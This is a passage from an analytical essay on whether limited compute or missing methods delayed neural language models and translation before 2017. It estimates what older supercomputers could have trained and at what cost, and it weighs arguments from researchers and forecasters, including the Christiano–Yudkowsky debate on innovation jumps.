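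Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain over LSTMs at 3,360-fold for a 2023 compute budget, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the same pattern holds at smaller budgets, a researcher with a 2003 budget would have gained even less from the methods of 2023.

Ho and colleagues warned that recent methods might bring little benefit at much smaller scales. They also tried versions of the equation in which transformers had their own exponents, or in which the exponents changed over time alongside n and d. These predicted the held-out models about as well as the preferred version, so the data did not show which version was right.

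### The years before 2017

Ho and colleagues report that data from before 2017 are relatively sparse, but they do not say how many of their models date from those years. The number cannot be inferred from their 127 models without the transformer architecture, because researchers kept publishing recurrent networks after 2017. Anson Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that a lack of good data was a recurring problem that made the equation hard to fit.

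*The wikitext long term dependency language modeling dataset* (Merity, 2016) announced both WikiText benchmarks in September 2016, so scores published before then must come from Penn Treebank. WikiText-103 is more than 110 times larger than Penn Treebank, and the switch between these benchmarks probably explains much of the 40 per cent credited to "more text" between the recurrent network of 2012 and the LSTM of 2016. Google had already trained n-gram models on two trillion words in 2007, so text was not scarce in 2012, and this credit mostly reflects which corpora researchers chose and were able to train on.

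The same row gives about 56 per cent of the credit to scale and 44 per cent to algorithms, but these shares are not a reliable estimate for the period. The row compares only two models, and Ho and colleagues say that the shares are for illustration only. The calculation also applies one rate of algorithmic progress to 2012 to 2023, and the more plentiful later models largely determine that rate. The 44 per cent therefore rests mostly on the assumption that algorithmic progress was as fast before 2017 as afterwards.

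When Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change at the start of 2017, they estimated much slower progress before that date than after it. The difference was much smaller when they moved the break to 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and they did not consider the result strong evidence of a speed-up. They also fitted the equation to models other than transformers, which in the preprint gave a halving time of 8.8 months with an interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that models were becoming less efficient, so the fit could not establish that there had been progress.

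In 2014 the medium-sized LSTM of Zaremba and colleagues, with about 20 million parameters, had a perplexity of 82.7 on Penn Treebank. In 2017 the 24-million-parameter LSTM of Melis and colleagues reached 58.3. Perplexity thus fell by 11 to 12 per cent a year with networks of similar size and the same text, close to the overall rate of about 10 per cent that Ho and colleagues estimate. But part of the gain came from better dropout, which made LSTMs worse on the plentiful web text that Gundlach and colleagues used. Progress on Penn Treebank is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the same methods would have saved on a large corpus.

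The paper and its published fits thus do not support a separate estimate for the years before 2017. They contain no evidence about translation or about the years before 2012. About 80 per cent of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, at least a hundred times as much as the 2003 language model from Bengio's group. Extending the 7.5-month halving time back to 1997 would imply that the methods of 2014 were about 150 million times as efficient as those of 1997. This is implausible, and none of the retraining experiments suggests a gain close to that.

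## What older computers could have trained

Published results are too sparse to show how much extra compute helped before 2012. Another approach is to estimate how long an older machine would have taken to train a later model, by dividing the number of arithmetic operations in the training by the machine's speed. Bloggers and researchers have done this for computers of 1946, 2005 and 2012.

Such a division shows only that enough computing power existed somewhere. A language researcher also had to be able to afford it, and someone needed a reason to pay for it. These three limits eased at different times.

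### GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2005

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The blogger Dynomight collected four estimates of its training compute, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settled on 10²¹. The fastest computer of late 2005, BlueGene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which gives

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

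The figure of 10²¹ may be too high. One of the two largest estimates is for a different model the same size as GPT-2, trained on 14 times as much text. Another is based on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for two days, but according to a post quoted by Willison (2026), the run used 32 chips for seven days. That is less than half the chip time and would lower the estimate from 8 × 10²⁰ to 3.5 × 10²⁰. The smallest estimate may be too low, because it counts only one pass through the text, and Dynomight notes that GPT-2 was trained on several.

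The speed is also optimistic, because it comes from Linpack, a test that solves a large system of linear equations and suits such machines unusually well. TOP500 (2006), a ranking of supercomputers, lists BlueGene/L's peak as 3.67 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second. At 25 per cent of that peak, training GPT-2 would have taken 126 days.

That still assumes that someone in 2005 knew how to build a transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate in their preprint that an LSTM would have needed 7.2 times as much compute as a transformer, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the figure at 77 to 352 times. Methods have also improved since GPT-2. The post that Willison quotes describes a model that beat GPT-2's score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100 GPUs. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes a peak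 of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation for that chip. On those assumptions, the run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Methods | Time to match GPT-2 on BlueGene/L at 25 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2026 | 4 days |
| Methods of 2019 | 126 days |
| LSTM, 7.2 times the compute | 2.5 years |
| LSTM, 77 times the compute | 27 years |
| LSTM, 352 times the compute | 122 years |

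The answer for a single machine ranges from four days to more than a century, so it depends mostly on the methods one assumes.

For a history that ends in 2017, the recurrent networks of the period are also a better target than GPT-2. The largest LSTM language model in Jozefowicz and colleagues' 2016 paper took 2–8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and BlueGene/L could have trained it in 3 to 10 days at the same utilisation. One of Sutskever and colleagues' 2014 translation networks would have taken about seven hours. A computer of 2005 could therefore have performed the number of operations needed to train the best recurrent networks of the 2010s.

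### What a language group could afford

Dynomight gives the price of BlueGene/L as $290 million. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002), the $290 million contract also covered a second supercomputer, and the US government wanted both mainly to simulate ageing nuclear weapons. IBM also sold smaller versions. *IBM's Blue Gene Supercomputer is For Sale* (Boulton, 2004) reported a starting price of $1.5 million and a choice of 1 to 64 racks. Iowa State University bought one rack for $1.25 million, with a National Science Foundation grant covering nearly half. By June 2006, MIT and Boston University had identical machines.

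The next table assumes 25 per cent utilisation throughout.

| Machine, June 2006 | Peak FLOP per second | One 2014 translation network | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, Livermore | 3.67 × 10¹⁴ | 7 hours | 126 days |
| Blue Gene at IBM's Watson research centre | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 21 hours | 1.1 years |
| One rack, as at MIT | 5.7 × 10¹² | 18 days | 22 years |

A university with one rack of computers could have done the arithmetic needed to train the 2014 network eight years earlier. At 10 per cent utilisation, about what Sutskever and colleagues got from their GPUs, it would have taken 44 days.

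A university could not have afforded to train GPT-2, but a government perhaps could have. About 22 racks could have trained it in a year, at a cost of $28 million to $33 million. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) shows $57.4 million for language translation research that year. The racks would have taken about half of that budget, which is a lot for one experiment, but agencies do sometimes spend that much on equipment.

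In the 1990s researchers could afford far less computing power. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), describes how AI researchers went from $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. The falling budgets cancelled out the improvement in hardware, so a typical AI program had about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. By 1997 a personal computer could run over 100 million instructions per second. If each instruction did one useful operation, such a machine would have needed about 700 years to train the 2014 translation network.

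### Two calculations for 2012

In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) asked how large a training run was possible in 2012 with an unlimited budget. They used a program they wrote for Epoch AI, which simulates how calculations and data move between chips. The simulated chip was the GTX 580, the consumer GPU used for AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. In the simulation, a three-month run could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which they compare to GPT-4, before utilisation fell below 80 per cent of the best achievable. The run would have needed 16 million GPUs, costing about $5 billion at $300 each.

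The arithmetic is sound. At their peak rate of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second each, 16 million GPUs could do 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about twice what the training run needs. But Erdil and Besiroglu guessed several of the inputs, including the highest achievable utilisation (85 per cent) and the network delays. Their simulation also assumes ideal conditions, and the price excludes the rest of the computers, the network and the electricity. At their rated 244 watts each, the GPUs alone would have drawn 3.9 gigawatts.

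MIT FutureTech priced the same 10²⁶ FLOP, its rough figure for a current Claude Opus model, on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012. Titan cost $97 million and had a peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. With a seven-year life and 25 per cent utilisation, one Titan could do about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and electricity would add $30 million. The run therefore needs the whole working life of 67 Titans:

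67 × $127 million ≈ $8.5 billion,

or about $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

This price per operation is a poor guide to what a buyer would have had to pay at the start. Sixty-seven Titans would have taken seven years to finish the training. To finish in three months, a laboratory would have needed about 1,900 of them, for $185 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu's GPUs cost far less because they were consumer chips, about 19 times cheaper per operation at peak, and because the simulation assumes twice the utilisation. Part of the price difference arises because Titan's peak is for 64-bit arithmetic, at which a GTX 580 runs at an eighth of its usual speed.

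MIT FutureTech based its 1946 estimate on ENIAC, an early electronic computer that performed about 500 operations per second. On ENIAC, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $9 billion trillion, about 70 million times the world's current GDP. (MIT FutureTech writes that the cost then fell 719 trillion-fold by 2012, but the drop calculated from its own totals is 719 billion-fold.) Training even the largest translation network of 1997 would have taken about 4,400 years on ENIAC.

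No one could have bought 10²⁶ FLOP of computing in 2005 either. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) gives the combined speed of the 500 fastest computers as 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together they would have needed about 1,400 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

GPT-2's 10²¹ FLOP of training would have cost about $120,000 in 2012 at MIT FutureTech's rate. A three-month run on GTX 580s at only 10 per cent utilisation would have needed about 810 GPUs, worth $244,000. A large company could easily have paid that. In 2014, Sutskever and colleagues trained each of their networks with 80 GPU-days, about 1/900 of what the GPT-2 run would have needed.

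### Memory, communication and software

Each of BlueGene/L's 65,536 nodes had only 512 megabytes of memory. Training GPT-2 requires storing its weights, their gradients and two running averages for the optimiser, about 24 gigabytes, so each copy of the model would have needed many nodes. With 128 nodes per copy, the machine could have held 512 copies. GPT-2's training used batches of 512 sequences, so each copy could have processed one sequence per update.

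Communication between the copies would not have been a serious problem, because the processors were so slow. One update takes 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 51 seconds at 25 per cent utilisation. In that time each node would have had to share about 47 megabytes of gradients for its 12 million weights, which even the Gigabit Ethernet that half of the TOP500 machines used could have handled. The nodes within a copy would have exchanged much more data, because each layer needs results from all of them, and this could have reduced utilisation below 25 per cent.

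A later machine in the same family provides some evidence. In *Parallel deep neural network training for LVCSR tasks using blue gene/Q*, Sainath, Chung and colleagues (2014) trained speech recognition networks at IBM on a Blue Gene/Q up to 11 times faster than on one GPU. So networks could be trained on a Blue Gene, but an 11-fold gain from thousands of processors is modest. The gain also does not measure the hardware alone, because they used a training algorithm better suited to many processors than the GPU baseline's.

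Software would have been a bigger obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu's simulated run splits the work in three ways at once: 1,024 groups of GPUs handle different data, each group divides the layers into 32 stages, and 512 GPUs share the calculations within each stage. Nobody had trained a network this way in 2012. Google's landmark 2016 translation run used only 96 GPUs.

These calculations also count only one successful run. Researchers in 2005 would first have had to find the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings, and most of their attempts would have failed. BlueGene/L led the rankings for three and a half years, long enough for only ten runs of 126 days. Researchers could have settled many of the choices with small experiments, but they could not have learned from them how to keep a very large network stable.

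### Was there enough text?

A reader of Dynomight's post doubted that GPT-2 would have had enough training data in 2005. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from more than 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Reddit was founded in 2005, so this way of finding good pages did not exist yet.

By 2007 Google had more than enough text. It was training n-gram models on two trillion words, and forty gigabytes of English is roughly 7 billion. But Google's text was private, and the large supercomputers belonged to other organisations. A university with a Blue Gene rack would have had to collect its own web text, which was possible but a substantial project.

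The shortage of text is a stronger objection to the calculations for 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for transformers, a run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens, roughly nine times the number of words in Google's collection. MIT FutureTech acknowledges that the cost of text would have been very high, but leaves it out of its estimates. Much of the text on today's web exists only because billions of people later got cheap computers.

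### Nobody knew what it was worth

IBM's Watson research centre had both a supercomputer and a translation group. In 2005 its new Blue Gene was the second-fastest computer in the world. That November, IBM won a $12.9 million agreement from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for work at the same site, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation*. But *IBM unveils new supercomputer* (2005) listed mostly scientific simulations as the machine's uses, starting with protein dynamics. Six years later CNNMoney reported that IBM used it primarily for physics, semiconductors and systems technology. IBM evidently had other priorities for the machine, though it could have trained a translation network like that of 2014 in less than a day.

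Dynomight thinks people made such choices because they didn't know what the payoff would be. When the United States decided in 1961 to land people on the moon, engineers knew roughly what it would take and everyone knew what success would look like. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what resources that would take or how useful the result would be. Dynomight imagines a civilisation that rebuilds the technology of 2005 and remembers only that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful text generator. Dynomight thinks, but is not certain, that this civilisation would build one sooner than we did.

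There is good evidence that language researchers bought compute when they knew how much it would improve their models. Google, for example, kept adding processors to its n-gram models because each doubling of the text brought a predictable gain. Moravec describes computer chess as another exception to the shortage of computing in AI, because its prestige attracted large computer companies. Neural language models lacked that prestige, and researchers did not know how much more compute would improve them.

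Still, people who trusted the message in Dynomight's thought experiment would have had to invent better methods before it came true, because 10²¹ FLOP would not have produced GPT-2 with the LSTMs of 2005. Knowing that a solution existed would have helped them keep looking, but they would not have known which methods to look for.

The power law that Hestness and colleagues measured for LSTMs in 2017 already held at a scale that was feasible in 2005, so researchers then could also have used a similar curve to predict the perplexity of larger models without training them. The curve would not have shown that a model with low perplexity can write usable paragraphs, which a funder would have wanted to know.

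Dynomight argues that cheaper compute eventually got around this problem by letting people run larger experiments. Promising results attracted more researchers and money, which led to better ideas and still larger experiments. The 2014 translation network shows how this process could start. In 2006, the arithmetic for training it would have occupied a $1.25 million machine for 44 days at 10 per cent utilisation. By 2012, eight GTX 580s, costing about $2,400, could have done it in 20 days at the same utilisation. At that price, researchers could have tried the idea without first convincing anyone that it would work.

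## How researchers and forecasters argue from this history

Some researchers who worked on neural networks in these years say slow computers held back progress, while others put more weight on missing methods. Forecasters use the same history to predict how AI will develop. Most of these accounts were written after neural networks had succeeded, and several of the writers have careers or companies that depend on the answer.

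### Recollections of slow computers

The Google engineer Jeff Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once. He was convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let the networks solve more interesting problems. In hindsight, he thinks the networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990.

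A million is plausible for language. From the largest translation network of 1997 to Google's translation run of 2016, training compute grew somewhere between 600,000-fold and 2 million-fold. But Dean also writes that Moore's law began to provide such computers in about 2008, and that can't be the whole explanation. Doubling every 18 months for 18 years gives only

2¹² ≈ 4,100.

GPUs could have supplied much of the rest, since Dean cites one 2008 experiment in which they ran up to 72.6 times as fast as ordinary processors. The remaining factor of three or four would have required more chips or longer runs.

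The gap between 64 and a million matters more. Dean believed in 1990 that compute was the obstacle, but he underestimated how much was needed by a factor of about 16,000. A sponsor who had paid for the 64 processors would have seen little improvement and might reasonably have concluded that the idea was wrong.

In an oral history from Web of Stories, the speaker makes a similar admission about Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel computers in the 1980s. People tried neural networks on them, but the machines were "thousands of times too slow". The speaker puts the error at a factor of a thousand, or perhaps a million, and says today's algorithms are pretty much the same. The claim about algorithms is too strong for translation, because attention added nine BLEU points with the same GPU time.

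Accounts written at the time are more valuable than later ones, because the writers didn't know what would happen next. MIT FutureTech quotes a 1990 review in which Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that limited speed kept simulated networks "relatively small". But many of their contemporaries blamed the methods. By the 1990s much of the machine learning community had given up on backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, because it seemed to make poor use of extra layers and to work badly in recurrent networks.

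### Do ideas follow from compute?

MIT FutureTech argues that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute". It begins by noting that many of the ideas appeared early. In 1948, Claude Shannon described predicting English text from statistics. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation before it came into general use in the mid-1980s.

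MIT FutureTech admits that some key algorithms were still missing but thinks faster computers would have helped people find them sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted researchers and money.

The list of early ideas relies on hindsight, since it leaves out the ideas of the 1950s and 1960s that led nowhere. The claim about missing algorithms is plausible for attention, because researchers only saw the need for it once they could train encoder-decoders on long, real sentences. It doesn't hold for gradient clipping, which needed almost no compute but came about 16 years after researchers diagnosed the problem it addresses. More compute also leads to new ideas only if someone uses it on the problem. IBM's Watson centre had a supercomputer and a translation group in 2005, but there is no sign that it used the machine for neural translation.

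The claim about data is also weak for this period, because the text was available well before neural networks could use all of it. Koehn (2025) reports in *20 Years of WMT* that a language model in the 2014 WMT competition used 976 billion tokens of English web text. Five years later, GPT-2 used about 8 billion.

MIT FutureTech's calculations compare hardware with spending and set algorithms aside, so they cannot show that hardware held progress back more than algorithms did. They do support the narrower claim that cheaper hardware mattered far more than bigger budgets before 2012, although the published figures need correcting. MIT FutureTech finds that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012. Correcting a thousandfold error in its cost figures reduces this to about 1.7 times. But the growth rate it uses for investment, 1.5-fold a year, compounds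 to about 400 billion-fold over 66 years. No budget grew that much, so the rate presumably describes training compute. If so, compute per model grew slightly less than the price of compute fell, and spending per model did not grow.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of planning as if computing power were fixed, which leads them to build human knowledge into their programs. In his account, this helps at first and then stops helping, while computing keeps getting cheaper and general methods that can use a lot of it, mainly search and learning, eventually outperform these programs. His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, and a 1970s speech recognition competition in which statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of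 words and the human vocal tract.

Machine translation fits this pattern well. The first WMT competition, in 2006, included a rule-based system and others that used syntax. Statistical researchers spent years trying to add linguistic structure, but Saphra and colleagues point out that Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when Google retired it.

The lesson is much less useful for explaining why neural networks took so long to replace n-gram models. Both are general methods that learn from text with very little built-in linguistic knowledge, so the lesson doesn't help settle the hard question of which one to scale up. In 2005, a researcher who believed Sutton's argument could well have counted more n-grams, as Google did. Even in 2017, a 5-gram model beat a small LSTM when both were trained on about 100 billion words.

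Gates and attention are general methods too, and researchers had to invent them. Sutton briefly acknowledges this, writing that cheap computing became useful once "a means was found to put it to good use". Sutton built a career on learning methods of the kind the essay recommends, and all of the essay's examples are cases where general methods won.

### GPUs and the hardware lottery

Saphra and colleagues make a more specific argument about hardware, crediting GPUs with creating the conditions for neural translation. Chip makers could once shrink transistors and cut their power consumption in proportion. When that stopped working, they turned to parallel processing, and researchers began training neural networks on GPUs. Schwenk's use of neural language models in translation attracted little interest until Jacob Devlin and colleagues returned to the idea in 2014 and won a best paper award.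 Within about two years, neural systems were winning the annual competitions.

They also draw on Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery" (2020), in which a method succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. GPUs made large matrix multiplications with little branching fast. These make up most of a neural network's computation, while an n-gram model mainly looks up counts in memory. On this view, hardware affects which ideas look good. For example, the transformer and RNMT+, an improved recurrent translator from 2018, needed similar amounts of arithmetic, but the transformer did it nearly twice as fast per GPU.

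The timing is a problem for the simplest version of this argument. Dean reports a nearly 20-fold speed-up of a neural network on a GPU in 2004, nine years before Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's translation model. GPUs became much faster in between, but researchers also needed software and better training methods. The lottery also doesn't explain why LSTM language models needed more arithmetic than transformers to reach the same loss, since the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on how well a chip runs either model.

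Better software could also make up for limited hardware. For several years after Google launched its statistical service, large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly. Saphra and colleagues attribute the win to KenLM, an efficient program for building n-gram language models, running on machines that were ordinary by then.

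Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, has said in lectures that it disappointed at first because of both limited resources and poor methods. He says labelled data sets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow, and that researchers chose the starting weights badly and used the wrong non-linear function.

The list describes neural networks in general and needs changing for language. A language model needs no labelled data, because the text supplies the next word. LSTMs succeeded with the old non-linear functions, sigmoid and tanh, so a list for recurrent networks would include gates and gradient clipping instead of the choice of non-linear function. The four reasons are also hard to compare, because better starting weights take a few lines of code once someone knows how to choose them, while computers took decades to become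 a million times faster.

### How few GPUs the breakthroughs used

In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever how much compute new research would need. Sutskever, who had worked on both AlexNet and the 2014 translation network, answered that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. He argued that proving an idea takes some compute, but far less than the largest amount available.

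People sometimes cite this as evidence that ideas were always the limit, but Sutskever said that in the 1990s "the bottleneck was compute." He said researchers then had "pretty good ideas" but could only produce demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He claims that compute has since become so plentiful that researchers may not need much more of it to prove an idea.

The number of GPUs is a misleading measure of compute because each one had become so powerful. The two transformers in the 2017 paper's main results were each trained on eight P100s, with a combined peak of about 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Matching that peak in 2006 would have taken 13 Blue Gene racks at about $1.25 million each. But the smaller transformer needed only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single rack could have performed in eight days at 25 per cent utilisation. A well-equipped university could therefore have trained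 that model in 2006 if someone had known how to design it.

Patel objected that the transformer became standard only as people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), could pick the next transformer out of 50 ideas without the compute of its rivals. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute for research. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever therefore had a strong incentive to argue that research doesn't need the most compute, but the GPU counts are accurate regardless.

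Stephen Merity, in *The compute and data moats are dead* (2018), goes further, arguing that advantages in compute and data "rarely matter in the long run". Merity had been building language models on one GPU when a Google project beat Merity's results with an automated search over thousands of network designs. Merity spent months trying to catch up, eventually with 40 GPUs, and then gave up. While tidying some tutorial code afterwards, Merity found that a simple change let a single modest GPU beat all previous work within hours.

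Melis and colleagues independently reached a similar result with a well-tuned LSTM, although their tuning took about 1,500 runs. Merity also points out that the automated search used 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, while a later version took less than 16 hours on one GPU, at least 2,000 times less GPU time.

These examples show how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a result falls once the result exists. They are weaker evidence about who will achieve a result first. The automated search, for example, used a lot of compute before anyone found a way to do it with less. The benchmarks were also small, so Merity's rivals could gain little from training on more text. The essay's prediction that compute advantages would matter even less over time now looks wrong, since MIT FutureTech puts the cost of training a current Claude Opus model at about $105 million.

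### A world without the transformer

In 2021 the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky set off an argument about what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. One commenter was sure that "nothing" would have happened. In the commenter's view, recurrent networks stopped benefiting from extra compute at about 100 million parameters, and OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen it fail, and stopped. The commenter thought this was confirmed by the absence of any recurrent network that continued the trend.

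Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual in this way, because it depends on what researchers would have tried instead. By 2017 researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs, so the commenter could have meant a world in which attention never caught on, or one in which everybody used it but nobody thought of dropping the recurrence. Christiano described the transformer's history as taking the LSTM out of "the LSTM with attention".

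The commenter was wrong about the 100 million parameters. In 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues set a record with a language model that had 151 million weights in its LSTM layers alone. The commenter had better grounds for saying that LSTMs scaled badly, but the size of the handicap is very uncertain. From Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the commenter made a rough estimate of only about a sixfold handicap at GPT-3's scale, but considered this a lower bound because speech prediction was already close to its minimum loss. Gundlach and colleagues' later fits for text give a 352-fold handicap at 2023 levels of compute.

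Compute grew fourfold a year from 2014 to 2016. At that rate, growth would make up for a sixfold handicap in little more than a year and a 352-fold handicap in about four years. But laboratories probably wouldn't have kept increasing their spending that fast if the results had been disappointing. The commenter's scenario depends on whether investors would have lost patience before someone improved the networks, which scaling curves can't show.

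There is some evidence that others were close to the same ideas. Merity's 2016 language model could point back to recent words in the text, and a team at Facebook independently developed something similar at about the same time. The xLSTM experiments later showed that a recurrent network could perform about as well as transformers, though its designers were able to learn from the transformer. Researchers would therefore probably have found an alternative if the transformer had not been invented, but we can't tell from this evidence how long that would have taken.

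Koehn also sees the transformer as "a gradual evolution" from neural n-gram models to recurrent language models, recurrent translation with attention, a simpler form of attention, and finally attention without recurrence. Koehn has helped run the WMT competitions for two decades and was speaking at their anniversary, a natural occasion for stressing continuity. A list of successful steps also leaves out the failures and doesn't show how large each step was. Domhan's experiments provide some evidence about size. When Domhan turned a recurrent translator into a transformer one part at a time, no step added more than 1.7 BLEU.

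Saphra and colleagues, by contrast, write that "Progress is not continuous". They are describing the change from statistical to neural translation, when researchers replaced the whole system within a few years, while Koehn's list covers changes within neural networks. Both can be right, and forecasters can find examples of either smooth progress or sudden jumps.

### Will the jumps get smaller?

Yudkowsky expects more innovations as large as the transformer. He thinks that techniques eventually stop benefiting from extra training, so progress depends on finding new ones, and that many remain to be found. He thought human-level AI would need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. He also guessed that the methods from before the transformer would have failed or levelled off at the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, which had 117 million parameters. That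 guess was probably wrong, because larger LSTMs were already working in 2016.

Christiano expects the jumps to shrink as a field grows. When few people work on a problem, one group can find something that everyone else missed. In a crowded field with more money at stake, each group does a smaller share of the work and competitors have already tried the obvious improvements. He expected that within a few years even an innovation equivalent to quadrupling the compute would be very surprising.

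At first Christiano thought the transformer's gain was too small to matter for this argument. He later read the 2017 results as a 10- to 100-fold gain and accepted them as evidence against his view. But the fairest comparisons between single translation networks give a factor of three to seven, which is close to his threshold of four. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain over LSTMs without attention at 2017 compute levels. Whether the transformer supports Christiano or Yudkowsky therefore depends on which older system it is compared with.

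There are also too few cases to estimate how often such jumps occur. Suppose attention and the transformer were the only two between 1990 and 2017, and that jumps arrive at random at a constant rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate then runs from about one jump a century to nearly three a decade. Two events are too few to show whether the rate is falling, as Christiano thinks it is.

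Christiano's reason for expecting a decline is more convincing than the historical evidence for one. By 2017 most of the changes that Britz and colleagues tested made little difference, as one would expect in a crowded field. But the transformer appeared that same year, even though Google and other large companies were already working hard on neural translation.

### Scale-dependent innovations and a software explosion

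Some forecasters think AI could soon improve its own software so quickly that progress would accelerate sharply even without more hardware. They often express this with the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough to overcome diminishing returns. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines an objection to this. When a method helps more at larger scale, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from extra compute. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay roughly constant, so r would be lower than past data suggest.

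Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company tested the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the older methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5-fold. Because r is based on growth rates, the correction is

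ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76,

so r falls by about a quarter.

The LSTM experiments give a rough check on these numbers. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer's advantage grows 1.8-fold with ten times the compute, or about 1.3-fold with three times the compute. Davidson's example implies almost the same growth (3.3/2.5). But if compute grows a thousandfold between the two measurements, the advantage grows nearly sixfold. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on a guess that companies privately compare models a year or less apart. Estimates that span a decade, like that of Ho and colleagues, are much more exposed to the problem.

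The correction also covers only the value of methods that researchers have already found. If compute stopped growing, they would have to find new ones without running larger and larger experiments. The years before 2017 are not a good test of how well that would work, because computing power kept getting cheaper.

### From the early laboratories to today's

Before 2012, few people knew how much a neural language model would gain from more compute, so few were willing to pay for it. That ignorance was one cause of the early delay, and it has largely disappeared. Laboratories now measure those gains and spend accordingly, so they are unlikely to overlook available hardware as IBM and others did in 2005.

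MIT FutureTech instead argues that progress may again have to wait for better hardware, possibly for decades, if the returns don't justify more spending. It calculates that spending on training would exceed the world's GDP by 2040 if it kept growing at the current rate. The calculation is sound, but the wait would be long only if algorithms can't advance much without more compute. The improvement of LSTMs on the Penn Treebank between 2014 and 2017 came partly from heavy tuning for a small benchmark, but it shows that progress can continue for a few years at a roughly constant model size.

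Small research groups may take too much encouragement from this history. Saphra and colleagues say that efficiency gains usually hold at different scales, so large companies can directly use a method developed on cheap hardware. Gains from the later changes to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested did roughly hold across scales, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did not, and neither did gains from the linguistic methods that had helped statistical translation when data were scarce.

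The gap in compute between small and large experiments has also grown. In 2014 Bahdanau and colleagues, at a university, trained their first attention network with about a tenth of the compute that Google used for one of its translation networks. Today, eight H100 chips running for a day at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than any training run in the 2017 transformer paper, but less than a 300,000th of the 10²⁶ FLOP that MIT FutureTech assumes for a leading model. A small group can still discover a method that works at its own scale, but it must extrapolate much further to tell whether the method will help the largest models.
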